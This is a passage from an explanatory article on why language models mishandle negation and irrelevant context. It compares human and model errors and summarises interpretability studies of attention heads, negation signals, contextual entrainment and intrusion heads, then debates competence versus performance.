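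People also did much better on the soup question when it was reversed. Told that Ali turned on the stove and the soup got colder, they usually worked out that the soup must have been on the table. So they had the knowledge they needed for the original question but didn't use it, which looks like a failure of performance rather than competence.

### Which parts of the model produced the human-like errors

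Studdiford and Lupyan then looked inside the models for the source of the resemblance. They studied attention heads, components that move information from earlier words to the current one. (The paper sometimes calls them "neurons", which usually refers to smaller components.)

They sorted the heads by what changed the answer. Take "The painting is north of Ali. Ali turns around." The researchers made two kinds of altered sentence:

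- In a content change, the painting becomes a mountain, which should leave the answer the same.
- In an abstract change, "north" becomes "south", which should reverse the answer.

They ran the model on an altered sentence, copied the activity of a single head, and inserted it while the model was processing the original. If $z_{\text{right}}$ and $z_{\text{wrong}}$ are the logits of the two possible answers, the effect of the head is

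$$\Delta = (z_{\text{right}} - z_{\text{wrong}})_{\text{original}} - (z_{\text{right}} - z_{\text{wrong}})_{\text{with the inserted activity}}$$

A head counts as content-sensitive if inserting activity from the mountain sentence has a larger effect than inserting activity from the "south" sentence, and abstraction-sensitive if the reverse is true. The models had heads of both kinds.

The activity of the content-sensitive heads better predicted which questions people would get wrong. When the researchers switched off (ablated) these heads, the model's answers quickly stopped resembling people's. Switching off the abstraction-sensitive heads had less effect than switching off heads at random. The same pattern held across the 15 models they analysed this way.

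This is fairly good evidence that the human-like pattern in these models depends on heads that respond to details like paintings and mountains. However, ablating those heads also made the models less accurate. A less accurate model will probably resemble people less too, which may explain part of the effect.

The conclusion about people is more speculative because nobody can switch off parts of the participants' brains to run the matching experiment, and two systems can make similar errors for different reasons. The researchers also couldn't examine GPT-5.2, one of the models that outperformed people, because its internal workings aren't public.

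### Short puzzles, with and without looking back

Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024) reached a much less favourable conclusion about models in an earlier comparison, *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*. They tested seven models, including GPT-4, on 40 short questions without negation. An invented example in the same style is "Ana phoned Ben and Carla was phoned by Ben. In this context, did Ben phone Carla?"

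Each model answered every question three times with no length limit and three times with an instruction to use one word. The 400 human participants each answered 20 of the questions three times. For both people and models, the researchers measured accuracy and stability, meaning whether all three answers were the same.

As a group, the models did no better than chance. GPT-4 was the most accurate at 83%, and Falcon and Llama 2 each scored 66%. People averaged about 90% and changed their answers less often. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models did not really understand language, possibly because they have no mechanism for combining word meanings according to grammar.

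Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, argued that the study had made people look better than they were. The statement and the question had appeared on screen together, so people could go back and check. Goldberg and colleagues repeated the test with 120 new participants. Half saw the statement and question together, as before. The rest read the statement first and could not return to it once they saw the question.

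| Who answered | Could people look back? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People, original study | Yes | 90% |
| People, new study | Yes | 85.2% |
| People, new study | No | 73.0% |
| Falcon-180B | | 76% |
| GPT-4 | | 81% |
| OpenAI o1 | | 100% |

The models' scores are for one-word answers. People did worse than Falcon and GPT-4 when they answered without looking back. Goldberg and colleagues consider this the more natural test of comprehension, because people usually reread a sentence only when they didn't understand it the first time.

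An autoregressive model only partly resembles the readers in either version of the test. It processes the statement before it reaches the question, like the people who couldn't look back, but it can still draw on its internal representation of every earlier word, which is more like having the page open. The version without rereading is better for measuring how well people follow a sentence on first reading. To compare what people and models can do with the same information, people should be able to look at the text, and when they could, they did slightly better than GPT-4. The journal version, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026), now says in its title that models do as well as people "or better", but for the 2023 models that holds only when people can't look back.

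Goldberg and colleagues also questioned the answer key. In one test item, Molly kissed Donna, and the question is whether Molly was kissed. The expected answer is "No", but people often kiss back. Two fifths of the questions involved actions like kissing, hugging and greeting, which people usually return. Human participants gave more wrong answers to these questions than to the others, as did Bard and Gemini, the weakest models. Both the human and the model mistakes may therefore reflect an assumption that people return such actions.

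Two people also re-marked the models' longer answers and judged that the original study had marked 25% of them too harshly or wrongly. Goldberg and colleagues found that Llama 2 gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one for every question, although it had scored only 66% when it wrote out its answers. The model evidently had the information needed to answer, but often didn't use that information in its replies.

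Some of the models' instability probably came from picking words at random, as in the bakery example, which has little to do with comprehension.

Some of the models' answers still seem unlike anything a person would say. In one test item, John read to himself, Anthony and Franck, and the question is whether Franck was read to. Gemini replied that nobody could be sure without knowing more, such as what John was reading. A different assumption about kissing can't explain that reply. But these answers date from early 2024 or before, and o1 later got every question right.

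### Sentences that are hard to follow

*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) gave people a much harder test, using seven sentence structures that psychologists already knew to be difficult. Four of these structures produce garden-path sentences, which lead readers to an interpretation they then have to abandon. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", most readers first think the man was hunting the deer.

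Participants saw the words one at a time, at two words per second, and then had five seconds to answer a question. Each person answered only one question after two practice items. The researchers gave the same questions to 31 models. The table shows GPT-5's results at low and high reasoning settings.

| Sentence | Question | Expected answer | People | GPT-5, low | GPT-5, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
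| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | Did the man hunt the deer? | No | 13.3% | 32% | 87% |
| The complex houses married soldiers. | Are there complex houses? | No | 18.5% | 45% | 81% |
| The policeman saw the lights were off. | Did the policeman see the lights? | No | 29.7% | 45% | 92% |
| The chef hired last month worked overtime. | Did the chef hire someone? | No | 41.7% | 65% | 94% |
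| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. | Can you ignore head injuries? | Yes | 28.0% | 83% | 82% |
| The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. | Who did the student like? | The teacher | 32.3% | 98% | 98% |
| The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain. | Did the barber climb the mountain? | No | 36.9% | 100% | 99% |

The first four rows are the garden-path sentences. The paper's summary gives GPT-5's average on them as 46.8%, but that was with little reasoning. With more reasoning, GPT-5 averaged about 88%. Extra reasoning didn't help every model and often made the smaller ones worse.

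People averaged 28.3% across the seven structures. Most of the questions in the table need only a "Yes" or "No", so guessing should give about 50% on those. Scores far below that can mean that people consistently misunderstood the sentence, or that they ran out of time, because the researchers counted unanswered questions as wrong. Running out of time may explain the score in the last row, since the sentence about the banker doesn't look hard enough for most readers to misunderstand.

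The deer question has a different problem, which is that its answer key allows no inference beyond the literal words. The researchers also tested an easier version of each sentence, without the garden path. For "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted," people still gave the expected answer only 19.1% of the time, so a model that answers "Yes" is giving the same answer as most people. Most of them seem to have assumed that the man was hunting the deer, which is natural to infer from either version. The garden path accounts for only about 6 points of the error, and the answer key accounts for the rest.

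### Where human and model errors diverge

Amouyal and colleagues also ranked the seven structures from hardest to easiest, for people and for each model, and measured how well the rankings agreed. For *n* structures whose ranks differ by *d*, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

OpenAI's o4-mini matched people most closely, at 0.93. With seven structures, this is the score if only two pairs of neighbours swap places in the order. Larger open models generally agreed with people more than smaller ones.

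People found all seven structures hard, but the stronger models had trouble mainly with the garden-path sentences. Amouyal and colleagues suggest that the other structures are hard for people because they strain working memory, while models can keep the whole sentence available and so have less trouble with nested clauses. A garden-path sentence also requires the reader to discard a wrong interpretation, and better memory may not help with that. The researchers present this explanation as a conjecture that still needs testing.

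People and models also differ on nested clauses. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested both on sentences with up to four levels of nesting. Models became steadily less accurate as the nesting deepened. On sentences that described plausible events, people's accuracy fell from 83% to 67% and then 39%, but rose to 72% at the deepest level. The researchers suggest that people may change strategy and pay closer attention to grammar when they can't rely on meaning.

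Whether a model makes human-like errors also depends on how capable it is. Amouyal and colleagues found that weak models did badly on both the hard and the easy versions of a sentence, while very strong ones did well on both. Only models in between did worse on the hard version, as people do.

People are more likely to forget an event after correctly answering "No" to a question about it than after correctly answering "Yes". For example, someone who saw a person drink white wine and correctly denied that it was red may later forget the wine altogether. *Negation-Induced Forgetting in LLMs* (Capuano, Boschert and Kaup, 2025) found the same effect in GPT-3.5 after the model read a story and answered questions about it. The effect was borderline in GPT-4o mini and absent in Llama 3-70B, but these two newer models forgot so little that it would have been hard to detect.

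### Making the comparison fair

People and models should have comparable time limits, though the limits can't be identical. Giving people five seconds while a model reasons at length favors the model. GPT-5's garden-path scores nearly doubled with more reasoning, and people would probably improve too if they could reread the sentence without a time limit. The best design would test both people and models with limited and extended time, much as Goldberg and colleagues tested people with and without access to the text.

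Instructions matter for both people and models. In the study of difficult sentences, the models saw four solved examples before each question, while people had two practice items. Goldberg and colleagues also asked people and GPT-4o to rate how grammatical some odd sentences were. People gave "More people have been to Russia than I have" an average of 4.85 out of 7, although linguists consider it ungrammatical. GPT-4o's ratings of similar sentences moved closer to the linguists' view when the researchers asked it to answer as a professional linguist would. Without that request, a rating that linguists consider wrong may be the one an ordinary reader would give.

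Researchers also have to decide which people to count. Studdiford and Lupyan excluded 20 of their 162 original participants for failing attention checks or answering too fast. This makes sense for measuring what attentive people can do, but it gives a higher score than including everyone would. Dentella and colleagues went further and compared GPT-4 with the 51 people who got everything right, the top eighth of the group. Their comparison shows that some people beat GPT-4, but it gives little information about a typical reader.

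Participants in online studies may now get a chatbot to answer for them, which would make people and models look more alike than they are. Studdiford and Lupyan collected their main human data in January 2025, before AI agents that could complete such surveys were common. They also looked for a separate group of participants whose answers matched the models' suspiciously well and found no sign of one.

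## What happens inside models that fail

When a model completes "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" with "frog", the "not" may have had no effect on its processing, or it may have had an effect that didn't prevent the wrong answer. The output is the same in both cases, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell them apart.

### How researchers look inside a model

A transformer has a long list of numbers for each token in the prompt, which it updates in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP, which works on each token's list separately. Both add their output to the list. After the last layer, the model calculates the logits for the next token from the list at the last position in the prompt. In a model with *L* layers, that final list is

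$$h_{\text{final}} = E + \sum_{i=1}^{L} (A_i + M_i)$$

Here *E* is the token's starting list, and $A_i$ and $M_i$ are what the attention heads and the MLP in layer *i* added. Because the final list is a sum, researchers can estimate how much each component raised or lowered a particular word's logit.

Researchers can also read an intermediate state with a technique called the logit lens. They take a list of numbers from partway through the model, or the output of one component, and convert it to logits as if it were the final list. This shows which words would score highest at that point, but not whether the model later uses that information.

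Ablation means switching off a component to see what it contributes. Damage to almost any part of a model can affect its answers, so careful researchers also switch off the same number of randomly chosen components for comparison.

Activation patching, which Studdiford and Lupyan used to study human-like errors, copies a model's internal activity from its run on one prompt into its run on another. Suppose a model correctly answers "frog" when asked for an amphibian and "dog" when asked for an animal that is not an amphibian. If copying one attention head's output from the first run into the second changes the answer from "dog" to "frog", the head's normal output in the second run was helping the model respond to "not".

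In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) applied patching and ablation to GPT-2 Small, a very small model from 2019. They used pairs of sentences about abilities, such as one with "can jump" and one with "cannot jump". The attention heads that mattered most for negation were in layers 4 to 6. Switching these heads off made the model less sensitive to negation on the researchers' own sentences, but slightly more sensitive on an outside set of 360 pairs. A head's apparent role can therefore depend on the sentences used to study it.

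### A response to "not" that is too small

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six open models with about 7 billion weights each and no instruction tuning. They worded each of 162 questions four ways, giving 648 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair contains "not", and the other has a word like "indeed" in its place. Each pair comes with two answers, such as "frog" and "dog", and a model is right if it gives the correct answer the higher logit.

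They also measured sensitivity, the share of pairs in which "not" moved the logits in the right direction, even if the answer stayed the same. The table below uses invented logits. In the first two rows, "not" narrows the gap between two answers without reversing it, as in the bakery example.

| Prompt | Logit of "frog" | Logit of "dog" | Lead of "frog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a | 6.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
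| An animal that is not an amphibian is a | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| The same, with late attention blocked | 2.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 |

This pair counts as a success for sensitivity because the gap shrank, but as a failure for accuracy because "frog" still has the higher logit. In the third row, the researcher has blocked some later attention heads that were adding 1.5 to the logit of "frog", and "dog" now has the higher logit.

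The real models showed the same pattern:

| Model | Right with "indeed" | Right with "not" | Logits moved the right way | Right with "not", late attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
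| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

The word "not" reversed nearly half of Llama's answers, even though its score of 50.5% is about what guessing between two answers would give. If Llama had ignored "not" completely, it would have preferred the "frog" answer about 95% of the time in both versions and scored only about 5% on the negated one. In most of the remaining pairs, "not" reduced the wrong answer's lead without eliminating it.

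Zhou and colleagues blocked attention heads by letting them attend only to the current token and a start-of-text marker that carries no information about the question. Heads often attend to that marker when their output isn't needed, so this should disrupt the model less than setting the head's output to zero. In Llama, nearly 80% of the attention from the last position already went to those two tokens.

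Zhou and colleagues then blocked every attention head from a given layer onwards, trying each layer as the starting point. Llama did best when the blocking started at layer 17 of 32. Accuracy on the affirmative prompts had nearly reached its normal level by that layer, so the later heads contributed little on those prompts and lowered accuracy on the negated ones. They call these later heads shortcut heads because the heads seem to promote words that commonly appear with "amphibian", whether or not the prompt is negated.

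Blocking these heads removed only about a third of Llama's errors on negated prompts, so the other errors need another explanation. The figure may also be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the best layer using the same questions they reported results on.

The researchers also tested versions of OLMo 2 saved at different points in pretraining. Accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early on, then recovered and levelled off. They take this as a sign that the shortcut heads formed early. The pattern resembles the temporary fall in accuracy that some larger models showed on NeQA.

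### Suppression and construction

A model could correctly answer a negated prompt, such as one asking for an animal that is not an amphibian, in two obvious ways. In suppression, it raises the logits of animal words in general and then lowers those of amphibians. In construction, it combines "not" and "amphibian" into a representation of something else, such as a mammal, and raises the logits of words that fit it.

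Zhou and colleagues found evidence of both. In Llama 3.1-8B, the process seems to go roughly as follows:

1. Early attention heads move information about "not" to the position of the negated word. By layer 4, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the numbers at that position whether the prompt contained a negation.
2. Around layer 14, other heads carry the combined information to the last position in the prompt. Blocking attention there made accuracy on negated prompts fall sharply.
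3. The output of these heads favours words that fit the negated phrase. The logit lens gave "solid" for "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia" and "inland" for "not located near the ocean".
4. MLPs in later layers turn this into specific answers. For "not gas", one feature in these layers favoured "metal" and "silver".

To see how common this was, Zhou and colleagues used a language model to check the ten words that attention raised most in each layer from 10 to 18. It found at least one word related to the negated phrase in more than 80% of the prompts. Among the words that attention lowered most, it found words related to the original concept in more than 30% of prompts. Zhou and colleagues conclude that construction plays the larger role.

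The percentages are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Taking ten words from each of nine layers gives up to 90 chances of a match, and the instructions listed "Remaining" as an example of a word that fits "not biodegradable". Running the same search on prompts without "not" would show how many matches turn up anyway. The lowest-scoring words may also be harder to interpret than the highest-scoring ones. The evidence on specific features comes from a small sample, since the researchers examined about 20 prompts by hand and found features they could interpret in only 8.

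"Not gas" covers liquids as well as solids, so "solid" captures only part of its meaning. A model that builds a typical alternative will do well when asked to name something that isn't a gas, but it could fail when it also has to account for liquids. Zhou and colleagues cite brain research in support of construction, including a study by Zuanazzi and colleagues, but the weakened representations found in that study seem closer to suppression.

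### How a model switches to another answer

Yoon and colleagues studied questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Models often gave the same answer to these questions as they did without the "not". The researchers first looked at cases where the model did give a suitable alternative, such as "Paris". Most of their results come from Gemma 3-12B.

They first patched the routes that information takes through the prompt, replacing what each route carried in the negated prompt with what it carried in the ordinary one. For each route, they measured how far this moved the gap between the two answers back toward its value without "not". Patching the route from "not" straight to the last position moved the gap only 1.3% of the way. Patching the route from "not" to words such as "the capital of", in layers 8 to 11, moved it 15%. Information from those words then reached the last position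 in layers 22 to 25. As in the other study, most of the effect of "not" goes through other words.

Adding "not" to a question changed the model's numbers at the last position in much the same direction, whatever the question was about. Yoon and colleagues call this shared change the negation signal. To test it, they averaged the change over many questions and subtracted the average from the model's numbers for a negated prompt. When they did this at layer 24, Gemma returned to its original answer in 41.8% of cases, compared with 4.6% when they subtracted nothing.

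The signal mattered less in the other model families. Subtracting it at layer 24 raised the figure from 1.1% to 11.6% in Qwen3.5-9B and made almost no difference in Llama 3.1-8B, although layer 24 wasn't the best choice for Llama.

In Gemma, the signal leads to three changes in later layers:

- Some heads attend less to "Spain", which weakens retrieval of the original answer, "Madrid".
- Other heads attend more to "the capital of", which supports cities in general.
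- Some neurons, the individual units inside MLPs, favour a particular city, such as Paris.

The researchers tested the most important heads and neurons by restoring the values they had without "not". The table shows how far this moved the gap between the two answers back towards its original size, compared with restoring randomly chosen components.

| Components | Movement towards the original answer | Random components |
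|---|---|---|
| 5 attention heads | 21.4% | 2.1% |
| 256 neurons | 24.7% | 0.1% |
| Both | 35.2% | 2.2% |

Together, these components account for only about a third of the effect. The evidence for weaker retrieval is also less strong than the evidence for the neurons' role. In one head, attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model answered correctly, but restoring only the information that head took from those words changed the gap by less than 1%.

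The neurons tend to promote similar cities whichever country the question names. This would explain why models so often fail when the answer they must avoid is also the one they are most likely to give. A person asked for a city that isn't the capital of France can think of Paris and rule it out. Yoon and colleagues found no sign that Gemma reliably adjusts its most likely answer in this way.

### Why the switch fails

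When the model repeated its original answer, the same changes occurred but were smaller. In the head just described, attention to words like "Spain" fell from 38.1% to 17.2%, much less than in the successful cases.

The researchers then tried to correct these failures by strengthening the changes. They used 606 negated questions to which Gemma had repeated its original answer. Removing what five heads took from words like "Spain" left 94.9% of the answers unchanged. Doubling the effect of "not" on the 256 neurons left 58.6% unchanged, and doing both left 57.6%, so nearly all the improvement came from the neurons.

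Doubling the neurons' response also lowered the original answer's log-probability by 8.3 on average and the alternative's by 1.1. The doubling therefore worked mainly by making the original answer less likely, although the paper describes these neurons as promoting alternatives.

The response to "not" is weaker in failed cases, which fits the earlier explanation that it can be too small to overturn a confident answer. Yoon and colleagues also looked for stronger retrieval of the original answer in these cases but didn't find it in any of the four models, so they haven't shown where the extra support for confident answers comes from.

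### Training a larger response

To apply their training method, described earlier, the researchers calculate target logits for the first token of each answer:

$$z_{\text{target}} = z_{\text{original}} + \beta\,(z_{\text{negated}} - z_{\text{original}})$$

With β = 1, the target is the model's existing output for the negated question. The researchers choose the smallest β, no lower than 1, that makes another token lead the original answer by as much as the original answer used to lead. They cap β at 20 and leave the target unchanged if the shift cannot produce that lead.

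In the amphibian example, "not" shifted the gap between the logits for "frog" and "dog" by 4. Putting "dog" ahead by 5 requires a shift of 10, so β = 10/4 = 2.5. The target logit for "frog" is 6 + 2.5 × (4 − 6) = 1, and the target logit for "dog" is 1 + 2.5 × (3 − 1) = 6. The model then trains to match the probabilities that these logits produce, with a penalty for changing its answers to ordinary questions.

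On new questions from the collection used for training, Gemma changed its answer 96.6% of the time, up from 58.1%, and almost all the new answers were still the right kind. Other methods changed more answers but often produced the wrong kind. When the researchers simply penalised the original answer, only 54% of the changed answers were the right kind.

The method also helped in the hardest cases, where the answer to avoid was the one the model was most likely to give. The change rate there rose from 34.2% to 40.2%, so most of those failures remained. In the other cases, it rose from 53.2% to 67.1%. Both rates after training are well below the overall rates the researchers report, so it's unclear how they averaged the two groups.

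The results support the idea that "not" shifts the logits in a useful direction. They are much weaker evidence about the role of the particular heads and neurons, because the training method uses only the model's logits and would work the same way if other components produced the shift.

### Where the two accounts differ

Both studies found that information about "not" passes through other words before it reaches the last position, around the middle of the model. They also found that models respond to "not" by weakening the original answer and strengthening alternatives. Most importantly, this response was usually present even when the model failed.

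The two teams disagree about the cause of the failure. Zhou and colleagues blame separate heads in later layers that work against a correct response, so they block those heads. Yoon and colleagues think the response can be too weak or can favour the wrong answer, so they strengthen it. The logits alone aren't enough to identify the cause. If "frog" ends up 1 point ahead, the cause could be 1.5 points of unwanted support or a response to "not" that fell a little over 1 point short.

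In the first study, the alternative depends on what the prompt negates, so "not in Asia" leads to "America", whereas in the second, the model tends towards the same few alternatives whatever it has to avoid.

Both descriptions could be right, because the questions were different. "Not an amphibian" leaves other classes, such as mammals, that go naturally with the excluded one, whereas "not the capital of Spain" leaves thousands of cities, none of them the obvious opposite of Madrid, so the model may default to a city it produces often. The models differed too, since Yoon and colleagues used instruction-tuned ones. Blocking late attention while a single model answers both kinds of question would help compare the two explanations.

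### Words that become more likely because they are in the prompt

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Llama See, Llama Do* that when a word appears in the prompt, the model gives it a higher logit as the next word, even if it has nothing to do with the question. They call this contextual entrainment. For example, putting the random word "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes made "Promotion" a more likely answer. In their tests, the probability of such words often rose by a factor of 10 to 100, though usually from a very low starting point.

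The meaning of the added text also made a difference. False statements raised the logits of the words they contained more than true statements did. Sentences on a related topic sometimes helped, because they showed what kind of answer was expected. For example, Llama 3.1-8B's top completions of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football", but after a sentence about Russians speaking Russian, the top completion was "Spanish".

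The researchers gave every attention head an on-off switch and used training to find a small set of heads whose removal most reduced the effect. For questions about capital cities, they found 36 such heads out of 1,024. In one example, they told the model that the capital of Germany was Moscow and then asked for the capital of Nigeria. "Berlin" and "Moscow" were the second and fourth most likely answers. With the 36 heads switched off, those answers fell to 53rd and 68th. The model's performance on other tasks hardly changed.

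But entrainment doesn't necessarily cause a mistake. On the full set of test questions about capitals, the right answer ranked first with or without the distracting sentence. Its average lead over the distracting word fell from 10.8 to 7.7, which still makes it about 2,000 times as probable as that word. Entrainment is more likely to change an answer when the right one has only a small lead. It could help explain why BERT answered "talk" after "Talk? Birds can", as described earlier.

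### How an unrelated sentence weakens the right answer

Entrainment explains why "Computers" becomes more likely after the sentence "Computers are useful", but not why the logit of the right answer also falls. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) investigated this drop in open models with up to about 8 billion weights. The table shows how different sentences before "The capital of Germany is" changed the logit of "Berlin".

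| Added sentence | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

A fall of 1.1 makes "Berlin" about a third as likely relative to a word whose logit stays the same. But the other logits usually change too. In Llama 3.1-8B, short unrelated statements lowered the right answer's logit by an average of 1.45, but reduced its lead over the strongest competitor by only 0.28. In Qwen2.5-7B, short unrelated statements raised both.

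The researchers first checked whether the unrelated sentence disrupted what the model had retrieved about Germany. It didn't seem to, as the information at the position of "Germany" stayed almost the same. They then looked for heads that attended to the unrelated sentence and contributed less to the right answer when that sentence was present. They call these intrusion heads.

Each head's output is a sum of contributions from earlier tokens, so the researchers could separate the part from the unrelated sentence from the part from everything else. The part from the unrelated sentence raised the logits of words such as "Computers" but had almost no direct effect on "Berlin". "Berlin" lost support because the other part contributed less to it than it did without the unrelated sentence. The unrelated sentence therefore weakens the right answer indirectly, by leaving these heads less able to pass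 on information from the question.

Intrusion heads seem to differ from the heads behind entrainment. In Llama 3.1-8B, none of the 20 strongest intrusion heads was among the 36 entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues identified for capital cities. Most of the intrusion heads were in the last third of the model, while most of the entrainment heads were earlier.

### Blocking about ten heads

Kukreja and colleagues then changed about ten intrusion heads in each model, roughly 1% of the total, so that at the last position these heads could attend to everything except the added text. The researchers had chosen the heads using simple factual questions, leaving out any that also retrieve answers from useful text.

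They tested this on two sets of school maths problems with distractors, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages and a set about medical abstracts. They measured recovery, the share of lost accuracy that came back:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy with heads blocked} - \text{accuracy with distractor}}{\text{accuracy without distractor} - \text{accuracy with distractor}}$$

On the problems from Shi and colleagues, for example, Mistral 7B scored 66% without the irrelevant sentence, 38% with it, and 51% with it when the heads were blocked. Blocking the heads recovered 13 of the 28 lost points, or 46%. For Llama 3.1-8B, it recovered 71% of the loss. The average recovery across the four tasks was 57%.

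This is an impressive result for such a small change, especially because the heads came from a different task. The choice of heads matters, because blocking the top 20, including some that also retrieve useful information, recovered only about 30%.

There are some reasons for caution. The figure for the medical questions is 63% in the main results, but only 45% across the conditions in which every method was tried. Using the lower figure would reduce the overall average to about 52%. On simple factual questions, blocking a similar set of 20 heads had little effect in Llama and Qwen. It's unclear why blocking heads helps so much more with maths problems than with the kind of question used to find those heads.

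Someone also has to specify which part of the prompt to block, because the method can't distinguish useful text from irrelevant text. When a prompt contained both an unrelated sentence and one that gave the answer, blocking access to both made the right answer less likely in three of the five models.

The paper also reports a recovery of 97.6% from a different method, which replaces all the numbers at the last position with those from a run without the distractor. In Llama, this happened at layer 30 of 32, when the model has nearly finished computing its next token. Replacing the numbers that late is close to copying the answer from the other run, so it isn't surprising that accuracy returned to normal. The method also isn't a practical fix, because it requires a version of the prompt without the distractor.

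### Whether this applies to the strongest models

These explanations come from small open models and may not carry over to the strongest ones. The experiments require access to a model's internal numbers, which companies don't release for their best models. The main negation experiments used models with at most 12 billion weights, and the experiments with about ten intrusion heads used models with about 7 or 8 billion.

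GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 also repeated many of their answers when Yoon and colleagues added "not", but similar mistakes can have different causes. The models' developers could check the cause by looking for a negation signal and testing whether removing it brings back the original answers.

Some evidence suggests that entrainment changes with model size. *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) tested it in two families of models with up to 13 billion weights. In larger models, words from related or false statements got less of a boost, while irrelevant and random words got more.

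Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, tested 26 models, the largest with 72 billion weights. They measured how much adding a sentence to the prompt raised the probability that a model would repeat it. This increase was smaller in larger models, but the added sentence had a larger effect on the probability of other responses. A larger model may therefore copy less from irrelevant text and still be affected by it.

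Kukreja and colleagues tested a few larger models, but only with the method that copies from an undistracted run. An irrelevant sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1-70B on maths problems from 57.8% to 40.8%, and copying raised it to 65.6%. The larger model was therefore also vulnerable, but this test doesn't show whether a handful of heads was responsible.

Reasoning models are even harder to study in this way, because most of these experiments examine the first token of an answer that comes straight after the prompt. A reasoning model may write hundreds of tokens before it answers. If it starts by writing that the answer must not be Madrid, it repeats the negation but also adds another "Madrid" for its attention heads to attend to.

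## What the failures show about understanding

People who think that language models don't understand text often point to failures like these. Their argument has three steps:

1. A system that understood a text would change its answer when an edit changed the right answer, and would otherwise keep it.
2. Language models don't do this reliably. They repeat answers that "not" has ruled out, and they change right answers because of remarks about something else.
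3. Language models therefore don't understand the text they process.

The linguist Evelina Leivada and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus hold a view of this kind. Both worked with Dentella on the study of short puzzles, in which seven models as a group did no better than chance. The puzzles need no specialist knowledge, so ignorance can't explain the mistakes. Leivada and Marcus's view is also simple, because it explains a model's successes and failures in the same way. A model that matches each question to similar text from its training should do well on familiar wording and badly after a small edit.

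Zhang (2025) argues in *Comprehension Without Competence* that the failures come from the models' design. In Zhang's view, models can often state a principle correctly but can't reliably apply it, because the two abilities are separate inside the model.

### Problems with each step

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) describe a more cautious version of the argument in *Deflating Deflationism*. They imagine a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but scores at chance on everyone else's. The tutor should become less confident that the student understands arithmetic, since the student may have memorised the answers. Similarly, a model's failure should lower our confidence that it has an ability, but it doesn't prove that the ability is missing.

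How far our confidence should fall depends on how likely the failure would be in each case. If *U* means that the model understands and *F* means that it fails the test, then

$$\frac{P(U \mid F)}{P(\text{not } U \mid F)} = \frac{P(U)}{P(\text{not } U)} \times \frac{P(F \mid U)}{P(F \mid \text{not } U)}$$

Suppose we start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a model understands negation. If a model that understood it would fail a negation test 5% of the time, and one that didn't would fail 50% of the time, a single failure lowers the probability of understanding to 9%. But if the test is so confusing that even a model that understood negation would fail 40% of the time, the probability falls only to 44%.

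The first step of the argument is too strict as it stands, because people would fail it too. Many people answer "two" to the question about Moses and the ark. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this with a riddle in which a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says that the boy is their son. The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have given this answer even when the riddle said that the mother had died. In both cases, a familiar question may prompt its usual answer too quickly.

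*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) questions whether it's fair to excuse people's mistakes as slips while counting every mistake a model makes. Researchers can also score machines against an overestimate of human ability, a bias that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation".

The second step is true of some models on some tests. OpenAI's o1 answered all the short puzzles correctly, but GPT-5.6 Luna repeated about half its answers when researchers added "not". A model may repeat its answer without having ignored the word, since adding "not" nearly always moved the logits of the open models in the right direction.

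The third step is to infer a complete lack of understanding from some failures. Keller and Eisenmann argue that this inference works only if understanding is all or nothing. If it comes in degrees, a model that fails on some sentences may still partly understand them, or fully understand others.

### Competence and performance

Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence and performance in linguistics in 1965. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native English speaker who knows the right form but accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday". People also lose track of long nested sentences because their memory is limited. By contrast, someone who speaks only English can't follow Mandarin because they lack the knowledge.

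Firestone argues that researchers should look for obstacles to performance in machines, as psychologists do in infants. Babies seem to know something about gravity, even though their clumsiness makes them drop toys as if they didn't know that things fall. When they watch a puppet show, they look longer at an object floating in the air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that the floating surprises them.

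Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence without assuming that a machine "knows" anything. For them, it is the capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. They describe three kinds of obstacle that can hide it in a language model:

- The task may demand something extra. A model that assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair may still do badly when asked which sentence is better English.
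- The model may have too little computation available, for instance because it has to answer without writing out any steps.
- Another process in the model may interfere, as the later attention heads seemed to do with negation.

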